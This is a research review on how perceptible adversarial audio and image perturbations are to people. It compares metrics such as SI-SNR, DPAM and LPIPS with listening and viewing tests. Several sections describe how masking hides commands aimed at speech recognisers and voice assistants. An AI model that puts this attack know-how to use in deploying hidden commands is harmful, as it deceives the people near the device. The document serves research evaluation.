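Image metrics can work surprisingly well on spectrograms of sound. *What You Hear Is What You See* (Namgyal, Hepburn and colleagues, 2023) used 195 four-second music clips from 13 genres and four degraded versions of each, 975 clips in all. At least five online participants rated each clip from 1 to 5 without the original for comparison. The image metrics compared mel spectrograms of the original and degraded clips.

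The table shows Spearman correlations, with signs set so that a positive number means the metric agrees with the listeners' ratings. A limiter reduces the loudest peaks, and a low-pass filter removes high frequencies.

| Metric | Waveform distortion | Low-pass filter | Limiter | Added noise | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (image) | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| MS-SSIM (image) | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
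| NLPD (image) | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Squared pixel difference | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Fréchet Audio Distance (audio) | 0.39 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ViSQOL (audio) | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

NLPD compares two images at several scales after adjusting for local contrast, roughly as the early stages of vision do. Over all clips, NLPD and the two SSIM versions matched listeners' ratings better than the audio metrics did. Fitting NLPD to those ratings raised its overall correlation only from 0.633 to 0.643.

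The noise column is the most relevant to an attack that adds sound, and there the image metrics barely outperform a simple squared difference between pixels. In the low-pass column, every metric's correlation is close to zero. Namgyal and colleagues suspect that the filter and the limiter changed the sound too little, since listeners sometimes preferred the degraded clip to the original. If so, the low-pass and limiter columns show how correlations shrink when distortions are hard to hear.

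*AudioVMAF* (Biswas and Mundt, 2023) found a different failure when more of the high frequencies were removed. Five image-quality features, adapted to work directly on the waveform, rated the filtered audio almost as highly as the untouched reference. The paper used listeners' ratings of 24 speech, music and mixed excerpts from three MUSHRA tests, which included versions compressed at various qualities and the usual anchors, which contain nothing above 3.5 or 7 kHz. In the test with mono recordings, including the anchors lowered the best feature's Spearman correlation with the listeners' ratings from 0.74 to 0.41.

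Biswas and Mundt then turned spectrograms into colour videos and scored them with VMAF, a widely used metric for compressed video. VMAF also overrated the anchors, and its correlation with human ratings in the mono test was 0.85 without them but 0.40 with them. Filling the frame with repeated copies of the same spectrogram raised the 0.40 to 0.86, slightly above ViSQOL's 0.84. Without the colours, the correlation was 0.81.

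An attack that only adds sound doesn't remove high frequencies, so it would not trigger this failure. But copying the same picture several times more than doubled the correlation with listeners' ratings, although the sound was unchanged. An image metric that works on one kind of spectrogram may therefore fail on another. This makes the lack of detail about image size and scaling in Hussain and colleagues' description of LPIPS more serious.

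Neither Namgyal and colleagues nor Biswas and Mundt tested LPIPS itself. Their results make it plausible that LPIPS on spectrograms would roughly follow quality ratings over a wide range, but they don't measure how closely, and they don't help to interpret a value of 0.08.

### Metrics trained on whether listeners hear a difference

LPIPS was trained on the judgments of people who chose which of two altered images was closer to the original. *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) introduced DPAM, a similar metric for sound, trained on listeners' answers to the simpler question of whether two recordings were exactly the same or different.

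They gathered the answers as follows.

1. A program took a speech recording of about 2.5 seconds and degraded it at random to make the reference.
2. It chose a further distortion, such as noise, echo, MP3 compression, changes in the balance of frequencies, pops or dropouts, or a combination of these.
3. A listener compared the reference with the further distorted version and answered "same" or "different".
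4. The program used all of that listener's answers so far to estimate the strength at which the person would answer "different" half of the time, and played the next pair at that strength.

This procedure avoids spending listeners' time on differences that are obvious or too faint to hear. It produced about 55,000 answers, split almost evenly between "same" and "different". About 88% were consistent with the listener's final estimated threshold. The noise ranged from 66 dB to 2 dB below the speech, so the attack study's 0 dB limit is just past the loud end of this range.

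To build DPAM, Manocha and colleagues trained a neural network to give small distances to pairs of recordings that listeners called the same and large distances to pairs they called different. Like LPIPS, DPAM adds up weighted differences between features at several layers, but its network learned all its features from the listeners' answers. A second, small network uses the distance to predict whether a listener would answer "same" or "different". This links DPAM's distances to the point at which listeners notice a difference, a link that LPIPS lacks.

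The link between the metrics and human ratings depends on how cautious the listeners were. The researchers discarded anyone who missed an obvious difference, but this check can't exclude someone who answers "different" whenever in doubt.

DPAM did well where differences were subtle, but poorly on some larger ones. In *CDPAM* (2021), Manocha, Jin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding about 30,000 judgments in which listeners chose which of two recordings was closer to a reference. Before using any human judgments, they trained the network to recognise recordings with the same kind and strength of distortion. The table lists Spearman correlations with quality ratings from earlier studies.

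| Recordings | Squared difference | PESQ | ViSQOL | DPAM | CDPAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech with artificially restored high frequencies | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Speech with echoes removed | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Speech cleaned by neural networks | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Speech cleaned by older methods | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Separated sounds | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

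The two trained metrics are far ahead in the first row, which contains the subtlest differences. Listeners also judged which of two subtly altered recordings was closer to the original. DPAM made the same choice as the listeners 87.7% of the time and CDPAM 75.9%, but PESQ only 38.1%, which is worse than guessing. CDPAM, the later metric, is better overall, but DPAM, which was trained only on barely noticeable differences, did better on this test.

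The squared difference has the lowest correlation in nearly every row. It is the metric in the table most similar to SI-SNR, but the 2020 paper groups it with metrics that compare spectrograms, so its results may not apply to SI-SNR, which compares waveforms. *SAM Audio Judge* (2026), a paper on evaluating separated audio, cites earlier work for the claim that SI-SNR and related ratios correlate weakly with listeners' ratings, especially when distortions are subtle.

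Even the trained metrics respond to differences that hardly affect how a recording sounds. In *Audio Similarity is Unreliable as a Proxy for Audio Quality*, Manocha, Jin and Finkelstein (2022) cleaned the same noisy speech with two versions of a program. Listeners rated the results 4.02 and 4.10 out of 5, but the DPAM distances from the clean original were 1.35 and 2.77. The researchers then adjusted the second result until it sounded almost indistinguishable from the first, but its distance was still about 2.7. When they gave it the phase of the clean recording, the distance fell to 1.21 and the rating barely changed. They collected quality ratings but no same/different answers for these recordings, so "almost indistinguishable" is their own description. Still, it seems that a large DPAM distance, like a low SI-SNR, can reflect a phase difference that listeners don't mind.

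### Distortions that nobody optimised

The distortions in all these studies come from codecs, background noise, filters, echoes and imperfect separation programs. None of the researchers chose them to make a model fail. A correlation measures how closely a metric follows human ratings on average over the distortions in the sample, and an adversarial perturbation may be unlike any of them.

An attacker searches for a sound that the model is sensitive to. That sound could be easier or harder to hear than ordinary noise with the same SI-SNR, depending on how well the clean sound masks it. Ratings of ordinary noise can't show which, and an attacker who also optimises SI-SNR could further weaken its relationship with human ratings.

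Researchers could measure how often people hear a degradation at each SI-SNR and LPIPS value by running a listening test like that of Bereuter and colleagues on perturbed soundtracks, with the clean soundtracks hidden among them. Using 20 clips for each of the seven attacks of Hussain and colleagues would make 140 perturbed recordings, fewer than the 250 recordings that Bereuter and colleagues had 30 listeners grade.

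## Listening tests of adversarial audio

Ratings of codecs and background noise are only weak evidence of how people would react to adversarial audio. Several research groups have played it to listeners, and almost all of them attacked speech recognisers. Some asked listeners whether a clip differed from its clean version. Others asked whether a clip heard alone contained noise, which words they heard, or how good the clip sounded.

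These studies mostly report the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. It equals SI-SNR if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the clean signal, because the noise term in SI-SNR is then the perturbation itself.

SI-SNR stays close to the ordinary ratio when the perturbation is only weakly correlated with the clean signal. If the ordinary ratio is 0 dB and the correlation is 0.1, the scaling factor α is 1.1 and the remainder has 99% of the perturbation's energy. SI-SNR is then 10 × log₁₀(1.21 / 0.99), or 0.9 dB. At an ordinary ratio of 20 dB, the same correlation raises SI-SNR by only 0.1 dB. We can therefore compare the ratios in these studies with the 0 dB limit of Hussain and colleagues, unless a perturbation largely copies or cancels the clean sound.

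### Telling two versions apart

For *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues altered audiobook recordings so that a speech recogniser would output a sentence they chose. They recruited 80 people online, asked them to wear headphones, and gave each person 20 tasks from one of three experiments. The listeners didn't know the purpose of the study and could replay clips as often as they liked. The researchers excluded three people who got obvious questions wrong.

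In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) asked 25 colleagues and friends similar questions. The participants listened on their own phones or computers. About two-thirds used headphones, and 88% described their surroundings as mostly or completely silent.

Both groups tested four kinds of perturbation. For a plain perturbation, the program only keeps the added sound small. For a masked one, it tries to keep the added sound quiet enough for the voice to hide. A room perturbation has to work after simulated playback in a room, which requires a stronger sound. For a masked room perturbation, the program tries to make the added sound work after simulated playback while keeping it hidden by the voice.

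In one experiment, listeners heard two clips and said whether they were identical. In another, they heard a clean clip and its perturbed version and picked one. Qin and colleagues asked which sounded more natural, and Ettenhofer and colleagues asked which was the original.

| Clean clip paired with | Qin and colleagues: called different | Qin and colleagues: picked the clean clip | Ettenhofer and colleagues: called different | Ettenhofer and colleagues: picked the clean clip |
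|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 15% | – | 10% | – |
| Plain version | 76% | 82% | 100% | 80% |
| Masked version | 24% | 66% | 56% | 80% |
| Room version | 95% | 97% | – | – |
| Masked room version | 71% | 89% | 100% | 86% |

Masking makes adversarial changes to audio harder to notice. In the 2019 results, listeners said the version without masking was different from the original three times as often as they did for the masked version. In direct comparisons, they preferred the masked version 83% of the time.

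But some listeners could still hear the masked perturbation. Qin and colleagues call an example imperceptible if people can't tell it from the original, and their masked examples don't quite meet that definition. Listeners picked the clean clip 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two questions also give different estimates of how often people heard the masked perturbation, assuming that listeners who didn't hear it answered as if it weren't there. In the same/different test, 15% of answers would be "different" even if nobody heard the perturbation, so the rise to 24% means that people heard it in about 11% of pairs. In the forced choice, a score of 66% means that they heard it in 32% of pairs and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

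This is probably because listeners are cautious. Someone with a faint impression that something is wrong may still answer "identical", but has to use that impression when choosing between two clips.

The 2023 results show the opposite pattern for plain perturbations. Listeners called every plain version different from the original, but picked the wrong clip as the original 20% of the time. People can hear that two clips differ without knowing which is the original, especially if the clean recording already contains some noise.

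Perturbations that had to survive playback in a room were much easier to hear. Masking reduced the distortion, and listeners in the 2019 study preferred the masked room version to the unmasked one 91% of the time. But they could still distinguish the masked version from the clean clip in 89% of forced choices.

In the ABX test by Schwarzer and colleagues, listeners generally didn't detect the noise hidden in the input of speech denoisers. But results varied across listeners and samples, so some people may still hear it in some recordings.

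### Noticing noise in a single clip

Most people who hear a perturbed recording have no clean copy to compare it with. To imitate this situation, Qin and colleagues played one clip at a time and asked listeners whether it had any background noise, such as static, echoes or people talking. Ettenhofer and colleagues asked whether a single clip was clean or had unusual noise, artefacts or manipulations.

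The ratio in the table is the average over all the perturbed recordings of that kind in the 2023 study, including those that listeners did not hear.

| Version | Qin and colleagues: heard noise | Ettenhofer and colleagues: did not rate it clean | Average signal-to-noise ratio, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19%, or 6% among room versions | 18% | – |
| Plain | 66% | 86% | 22.7 dB |
| Masked | 23% | 64% | 7.1 dB |
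| Room | 100% | 98% | 15.6 dB |
| Masked room | 83% | 94% | 3.6 dB |

The best result for attackers is 23% for masked clips, close to the 19% for clean ones. Qin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two and consider this the most realistic of their experiments.

However, the result doesn't rule out a moderate difference. If the 77 remaining listeners were spread evenly over the three experiments and the three kinds of clip, each percentage is based on roughly 170 answers. A true gap of about 12 percentage points is still compatible with the data, and an even larger gap would be if some listeners were consistently stricter than others.

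The 83% for masked room versions also comes from this single-clip question, so these listeners noticed the noise without a clean version to compare it with.

The percentages depend on what else people hear in the session. In the experiment with room versions, listeners reported noise in 6% of clean clips, compared with 19% in the other experiment. Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to the obviously noisy clips in the same session, which made the clean ones easier to recognise. The masked clips shared a session with plain ones, most of which listeners found noisy, so listeners might have noticed noise in the masked clips more often if all the other clips had been clean.

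The 2023 results are the clearest evidence here against using energy to judge how noticeable different kinds of perturbation are. The masked perturbations averaged 7.1 dB and the plain ones 22.7 dB, which means the masked ones had about 37 times as much energy relative to the voice. Yet listeners rated 36% of the masked clips clean and only 14% of the plain ones.

Listeners also ranked the four perturbed versions of a recording from best (1) to worst (4). The average ranks were 1.18 for masked, 2.56 for masked room, 2.58 for plain and 3.68 for room. The masked room and plain versions were practically tied, although their average signal-to-noise ratios differ by 19 dB, a factor of about 80 in energy. The masked version, which listeners ranked best, had the third-highest signal-to-noise ratio.

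These comparisons come from a small study. Each person judged two clips of each kind, so each percentage is based on 50 answers. If the answers were independent, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 24% to 50% for masked clips, where the study found 36%, and from 7% to 26% for plain clips, where it found 14%. With so few clips, an unusually noisy or quiet recording could also have affected the result.

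Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) argue in *SirenAttack* that an attack doesn't need to meet the record industry's 20 dB guideline, because some noise is acceptable as long as it doesn't affect human perception. They ran a user study to support this. Their perturbed clips had average ratios of about 13 to 23 dB, depending on the model and the recordings.

Such ratios don't by themselves make an attack hard to notice. The plain perturbations of Ettenhofer and colleagues were at the upper end of that range, and listeners still objected to most of them. Du and colleagues also describe their clips as indistinguishable from the clean ones. This is a stronger claim than that people would tolerate the noise, and testing it requires listeners to compare both versions.

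### One attack at six signal-to-noise ratios

To learn how the ratio affects whether listeners notice an attack, researchers have to vary the ratio while keeping the attack the same. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) did this in an appendix to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*. Their attack, Occam, alters a recording so that a commercial speech service transcribes it as a command the attacker chose.

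Thirty volunteers, described in the paper as sensitive to sound, listened to ten perturbed clips at each of six ratios. They first heard examples of each category, then classified every clip as normal, noisy or containing talking. If they heard talking, they tried to say what it was. The last two columns give the share of answers in which volunteers recognised more than half of the hidden command after one or two hearings.

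| Ratio | Energy of the added sound, relative to the clean sound | Normal | Noise | Talking | Recognised after one hearing | Recognised after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 1/40 | 36.00% | 38.33% | 25.67% | 3.33% | 4.33% |
| 14 dB | 1/25 | 27.67% | 35.33% | 37.00% | 6.67% | 7.33% |
| 12 dB | 1/16 | 14.33% | 27.00% | 58.67% | 14.00% | 17.00% |
| 10 dB | 1/10 | 8.67% | 15.00% | 75.33% | 26.33% | 29.00% |
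| 8 dB | 1/6 | 4.33% | 11.00% | 84.67% | 31.00% | 31.00% |
| 6 dB | 1/4 | 0.00% | 4.67% | 95.33% | 43.67% | 43.67% |

Within this attack, as expected, each 2 dB reduction in the ratio made fewer clips sound normal and more sound as if someone were talking. At 6 dB, none of the 300 answers was "normal". A perturbation at 0 dB would have four times as much energy as one at 6 dB.

Each answer belongs to one category, so the "noise" column fell as the hidden voice became clearer and listeners switched their answers from "noise" to "talking". The fall doesn't show that the clips became less noisy.

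The top row is hard to interpret because the test had no clean clips, and some volunteers might have heard noise or talking in untouched recordings too. In the two studies that included clean clips and asked a similar question, listeners objected to at most 19% of the clean clips. If the volunteers in this test were about as strict, many of them heard the perturbation even at 16 dB.

The results also depend on the kind of sound. Occam starts from audio that the service already recognises as the command and gradually moves it towards the clean recording, so traces of a voice can remain, and people are good at picking out voices. If the added sound had been a hiss or a distant bell at the same ratio, the recording might have sounded normal to listeners more often.

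Zheng and colleagues provide evidence of this in another test, with 37 volunteers aged 19 to 24. The test included a second attack, NI-Occam, which blends the important parts of a spoken command into another recording. For comparison, the researchers simply mixed the spoken command into a recording at 7 dB.

| Added sound | Ratio | Normal | Talking | Recognised after one hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
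| NI-Occam | 9.65 dB on average | 3% to 15% | 26% to 32% | 4% to 12% |
| Spoken command, simply mixed in | 7 dB | 0% | 100% | 84% to 88% |

The ranges cover attacks on five voice assistants. The difference of 2.65 dB can't explain such a large gap. In the appendix test, lowering the ratio from 10 to 8 dB raised recognition after one hearing only from 26.33% to 31%. NI-Occam clips also contained audible talking much less often than Occam clips at 10 dB, although their ratios were almost equal.

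This supports Hussain and colleagues' argument that the structure of an added sound matters as well as its energy. But NI-Occam was better at hiding the command than at hiding that something was wrong with the recording. Listeners called most of its clips noisy and at most 15% of them normal. Zheng and colleagues, who developed NI-Occam, count "noise" as a good result for the attacker because, they argue, a room may be noisy or a loudspeaker faulty.

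They also warn that the ratio doesn't reflect how well a noise fits the background or whether it is concentrated in one short part of a clip.

### Which words people hear

Listeners can notice a perturbation and still understand the recording. Ettenhofer and colleagues asked each person to write down the words in one clip, including any in the background. All 25 participants transcribed the original words correctly, whichever version they heard.

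Only three of the 25 listeners noticed any extra words. Two heard something in the masked room version but couldn't identify it correctly. The third heard "please" in a plain version, where the hidden command was "Please open the door". Only about five people heard each of the five versions, so the test could easily miss a word that one listener in ten would recognise.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, hid short phrases in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite or a pop song. The perturbed clips made a speech recogniser output the phrase after playback through a loudspeaker and over the radio.

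| Music | Hidden phrase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Owl City | "open the door" | 13.4 dB |
| Owl City | "hello world" | 11.8 dB |
| Bach | "hello world" | 9.3 dB |
| Bach | "open the door" | 5.3 dB |
| Owl City | "ok google" | 2.6 dB |
| Bach | "ok google" | 0.2 dB |

Yakura and Sakuma report that no participant in their listening experiment heard the target phrase, and they conclude that the attack can go unnoticed. Their result supports only the narrower conclusion that the command can go unnoticed, because a listener who hears no words could still notice the perturbation as a loud scratching over the cello.

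A test showing only that listeners don't recognise the hidden phrase may be enough for an attack on a voice assistant, because people in the room might blame any odd sound on a poor loudspeaker. Such a test has little bearing on the attacks on video soundtracks by Hussain and colleagues, because those perturbations don't contain a hidden phrase.

### Quality ratings with a known reference

To make attacks easier to hear, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, trained a speech recogniser to ignore sounds that people can't perceive, which forces an attacker to add audible ones. A setting controls how much the recogniser discards. At zero it removes what a model of hearing classes as inaudible, and at higher settings it also removes some faint but audible sound.

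The researchers evaluated the result with a MUSHRA test, in which 355 people recruited online rated sounds against a known reference. Participants had to use a computer with headphones or speakers. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to tell the clean reference from a deliberately noisy anchor.

Each person rated six versions of each of six recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong. The versions were the clean recording, the anchor, a masked attack on an ordinary recogniser, and attacks on the new recogniser at settings of 0, 6 and 12 dB.

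The ratings differed strongly between versions. The version and the listener's age, gender and first language together accounted for 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that listeners clearly perceive attacks on the new recogniser.

That conclusion is plausible, but the overall statistical test is weaker evidence for it than the large numbers make it appear. The six versions include a clean recording and an anchor noisier than any of the attacks. Listeners would rate those two very differently even if one of the attacks were inaudible. Showing that people hear a particular attack would require comparing its ratings with those of the clean recording.

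The ratios in this study also need to be read differently because they are segmental. Eisenhofer and colleagues calculate the ratio in decibels for each 16-millisecond piece and then average the results, so pauses lower the average.

Suppose speech fills half of a recording at 20 dB above the noise, and pauses fill the other half at 20 dB below it. The segmental ratio is the average of 20 and −20, or 0 dB. The ratio for the whole recording is about 17 dB, because nearly all of the signal's energy is in the speech. A segmental ratio of 0 dB may therefore correspond to a much fainter perturbation than an SI-SNR of 0 dB.

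| Attack | Speech | Music | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, masked | 8.71 dB | 28.06 dB | 17.76 dB |
| New recogniser, setting 0 | 3.36 dB | 26.35 dB | 9.58 dB |
| New recogniser, setting 6 | −4.71 dB | 16.03 dB | −2.15 dB |
| New recogniser, setting 12 | −15.62 dB | 1.94 dB | −12.25 dB |

These are average segmental ratios over all successful attacks, not just the clips in the listening test. At the strictest setting, the ratio for music attacks is 14 dB higher than for birdsong attacks and nearly 18 dB higher than for speech attacks. But Eisenhofer and colleagues say the clips sound similarly distorted. They attribute the higher ratios to music's larger swings in energy, while the absolute amount of added sound is similar. If a single decibel threshold were used for all three, the music clips could pass while the others failed.

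The speech part of the test almost certainly included perturbations far stronger than the voice. Only two of 50 attacks on speech succeeded at the strictest setting, with segmental ratios of −13.6 and −17.7 dB. The test used two speech recordings for which the attacks on all four recognisers had worked, presumably the same two. Even allowing for the pauses, it would be surprising if listeners had not heard the perturbations.

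### Why the results differ

The results differ most for masked perturbations in single clips. Qin and colleagues found that listeners heard noise in 23% of such clips, while Ettenhofer and colleagues found that listeners did not call 64% of them clean.

The wording may explain part of this gap, because listeners who are asked about manipulations rather than background noise learn that somebody may have tampered with the clip. But the wording didn't make the 2023 listeners more suspicious in general, since they objected to 18% of clean clips and the 2019 listeners to 19%. They were also no more likely to report differences between identical clips in the same/different tests.

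A more likely explanation is that the masked perturbations differed. The two groups attacked different recognisers with different programs. Ettenhofer and colleagues used the more detailed model of masking, which treats tones and noises separately and should have made the added sound harder to hear. However, both programs penalise sound above the estimated limit rather than forbid it, so they can exceed the limit when the attack would otherwise fail. A perturbation its designers call "masked" may therefore be partly audible.

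Another possible cause is the 2023 survey's audio player, which displayed a small picture of each waveform. A listener who saw that the waveform was thicker during the pauses in one clip than in another could have called the clips different without hearing any difference. This would matter most when listeners compared two versions of a clip.

The effect of equipment is harder to assess. Headphones block some room noise and usually make faint sounds easier to hear. But Qin and colleagues could only ask online participants to wear them, and Ettenhofer and colleagues don't separate the answers of headphone users from those of speaker users.

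Eisenhofer and colleagues compared headphones with loudspeakers. Headphone users gave slightly higher ratings, but adding device type to the analysis explained at most 0.2 percentage points more of the variation. This suggests that equipment matters little for large distortions, but the result may not hold for a faint hiss, which laptop speakers might not reproduce at all.

Listeners also improve with practice. In the 2019 study, they were about 3% better at telling perturbed clips from clean ones in the second half of a session than in the first. Ettenhofer and colleagues tried to limit this effect by waiting until late in the survey to ask the questions that reveal what an attack sounds like.

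The choice of clips can push the result in either direction:

- Qin and colleagues drew 100 masked clips at random from 1,000, so their results should represent that attack fairly well.
- Yakura and Sakuma list, for each piece of music and phrase, the example with the highest ratio among those that always fooled the recogniser. Other examples that worked would have been noisier.
- Eisenhofer and colleagues also chose the cleanest examples, but this works against their own claim that the attacks are audible. A random choice would probably have made the attacks easier to hear.
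- Zheng and colleagues played only clips that fooled the target system in their test with voice assistants, which is reasonable because a failed attack has nothing to hide.

### Tests near 0 dB

The best evidence near the attack study's 0 dB limit is the 2023 result for masked room perturbations, which averaged 3.6 dB. Listeners rated 6% of these clips as clean, never called one identical to the original, and identified the original 86% of the time. They also understood every word. A perturbation at 0 dB would have 2.3 times as much energy relative to the voice as one at 3.6 dB.

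This agrees with the speech-in-noise hearing tests, in which people hear the noise clearly at 0 dB but can still follow simple sentences. Masking even helped hide the perturbations, although they also had to survive playback in a room, which made them harder to hide.

Yakura and Sakuma's Bach example is closer still, at 0.2 dB. But their published listening result is about the hidden phrase, so it can't show whether music at this ratio sounds clean. Eisenhofer and colleagues report segmental ratios that extend far below zero, but these aren't comparable with SI-SNR.

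None of these tests used the soundtracks of everyday videos. Even a weak hiss stands out against an audiobook's quiet background, whereas faint bells may pass as part of a street scene. People who haven't heard the clean soundtracks might therefore be less likely to notice something odd in Hussain and colleagues' clips than in altered audiobooks at the same ratio.

None of these listening tests includes LPIPS scores for its clips, so we can't tell from them whether people would notice a change that scores 0.08 on a spectrogram.

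## Viewing tests of adversarial images

Researchers who attack image models have run similar tests with viewers, and some limited or measured LPIPS. Most image attacks instead limit how much the pixels change. LPIPS became popular partly because these limits are a poor guide to what people see.

### Why limits on pixel change fall short

Attack researchers usually measure pixel changes with one of three distances called Lp-norms. L0 is the number of changed pixels. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, which the perturbation budget ε limits. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

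Two images can look alike even when the distance between them is large, because a slight rotation or shift changes nearly every pixel. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work, 32-by-32-pixel photographs of a dog and a horse. The rotated or shifted pictures look much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 colour values changed, and at least one value changed by 87% of the full range.

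To show that a small distance isn't sufficient, they ran three online studies, one for each distance, with 399 people in total. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing the best of ten labels for each. The images were either 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits or 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles, shown at their original size and enlarged two and four times. Some people saw clean images, some saw images from ordinary attacks, and some saw images altered to mislead people as well as the classifier. Nobody saw an altered image next to its original.

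In the L0 study, changing about 4% of a digit's pixels (about 31 of 784) cut people's accuracy to 3%. Guessing would give 10%, so people were mostly seeing a different digit. Sharif and colleagues stress that this shows what the limit permits, and that earlier attacks within it may still have been imperceptible. The images were also tiny. Changing 4% of the pixels in a large photograph might leave obvious specks but would rarely make a dog look like a cat.

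A limit on L∞ doesn't determine how visible a change is either. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that process images and text, ten people each viewed 40 images, ten from each of four attacks. All four attacks had the same L∞ limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The experimenters told participants that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two.

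These percentages rank the attacks but don't measure how often people noticed the changes. All 40 images were perturbed and each participant had to pick half of them, so the average over the four attacks had to be 50%, however visible the changes were.

### How LPIPS compared with what viewers noticed

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) wanted to train classifiers to resist every change that people can't see. They couldn't have a person judge each candidate image, so they used LPIPS as a substitute for human vision and tested how well it worked.

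Viewers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, followed the procedure of the BAPPS same/different test, seeing each image for one second with a quarter-second blank in between. In the pairs that differed, one image was a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the other was a perturbed version of it. Viewers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, a much lower false-alarm rate than that of the BAPPS participants.

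Laidlaw and colleagues define an attack's perceptibility as the share of its image pairs that viewers called different. They tested seven attacks at three strengths each.

| What the attack limits | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 distance | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Change to the values that JPEG compression stores | 6% | 16% | 51% |
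| Warping of the image | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Shift in colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS, first method (PPGD) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPIPS, second method (LPA) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

To compare LPIPS with other distances, they averaged each distance over the image pairs from each attack and correlated the averages with perceptibility. LPIPS with AlexNet features had a correlation of 0.94, the highest of the distances they tried. L2 distance did worse than even LPIPS computed with an untrained network. This is good evidence that LPIPS is better than pixel distance at comparing different kinds of change, such as warping and noise.

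The correlation of 0.94 is between averages, however. If viewers easily see the change in one photograph and miss it in another with the same LPIPS, the average doesn't show that difference. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how reliably LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular image.

The last two rows of the table suggest that LPIPS misses much of what makes a change noticeable. LPA and PPGD had the same LPIPS limits, but at the medium limit viewers called 27% of LPA's pairs different and only 9% of PPGD's. This may be partly because PPGD's images ended up further below the limit.

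*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested pixel distances, SSIM and distances between neural-network features in an experiment on just noticeable differences, and found that none matched people's judgments. A pixel distance based on the cubes of the changes did best, but considerable variation remained. The result may not apply to LPIPS, which normalises the features and combines several layers, but it is a reason not to assume that distances between network features match people's judgments.

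### The LPIPS values are on another scale

Laidlaw and colleagues set their LPIPS limits at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These aren't directly comparable with 0.08 because their formula, unlike the standard package's, leaves out the weights fitted to people's judgments and takes the square root of the total.

Squaring the study's limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 undoes the square root and gives 0.0625, 0.25 and 1. A value of 0.08 corresponds to about 0.28 on the study's scale, just above the lowest limit. At that limit, viewers called 7% of PPGD's pairs and 14% of LPA's pairs different. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. If they answered "different" at that same rate whenever they saw no change, they noticed the change in only about 3% of PPGD's pairs and 10% of LPA's.

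If the scales matched, this would be fairly strong support for calling 0.08 hard to notice at a glance. But the weights prevent an exact conversion between the scales. About half of the standard AlexNet weights are zero, so the package ignores some differences that Laidlaw and colleagues counted. The ratio of weighted to unweighted scores also varies from image to image, depending on which features the perturbation changes.

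The score also depends on the network used. Laidlaw and colleagues found that AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as those from ResNet-50, another image classifier. Squaring the distances makes the difference fourfold, so the same change could score 0.08 with AlexNet and 0.02 with ResNet-50.

They also made each perturbation against a classifier trained to resist that kind of attack. A perturbation that fools an ordinary classifier may look different at the same distance, and viewers may notice it more or less often.

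### What the Glaze survey asked artists

Two image-protection tools limit LPIPS to values close to 0.08. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that artists can run on their pictures before posting them online. It adds a perturbation, with a standard LPIPS budget of 0.05, so that an image generator trained on the pictures learns the wrong style. *Nightshade* (2023) uses a budget of 0.07 on 512-by-512-pixel images. A generator trained on the altered images learns false associations, such as drawing a cat when asked for a dog.

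A final image can slightly exceed either LPIPS budget, because the programs only add a penalty for going over it while they search for a perturbation. This happens when the gain in the rest of the objective outweighs the penalty.

Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 people from the art community, most of them professional artists, to choose the perturbation budget for Glaze. Each person saw three original pictures, each paired with its altered version, and said whether they would be willing to post the altered version on their own website instead.

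| LPIPS budget | Willing or very willing to post the altered picture |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 94.3% |
| 0.05 | more than 92% |
| 0.2 | about 33% |

The question was about acceptability, and people can accept changes they see. In the last row, a third of the artists would have posted the pictures changed at 0.2, although Shan and colleagues describe those changes as clearly visible. Artists had a strong reason to tolerate visible changes because they feared that generators would copy their styles. One wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." More than 80% said they already protected their work in more disruptive ways, such as adding watermarks or posting at low resolution.

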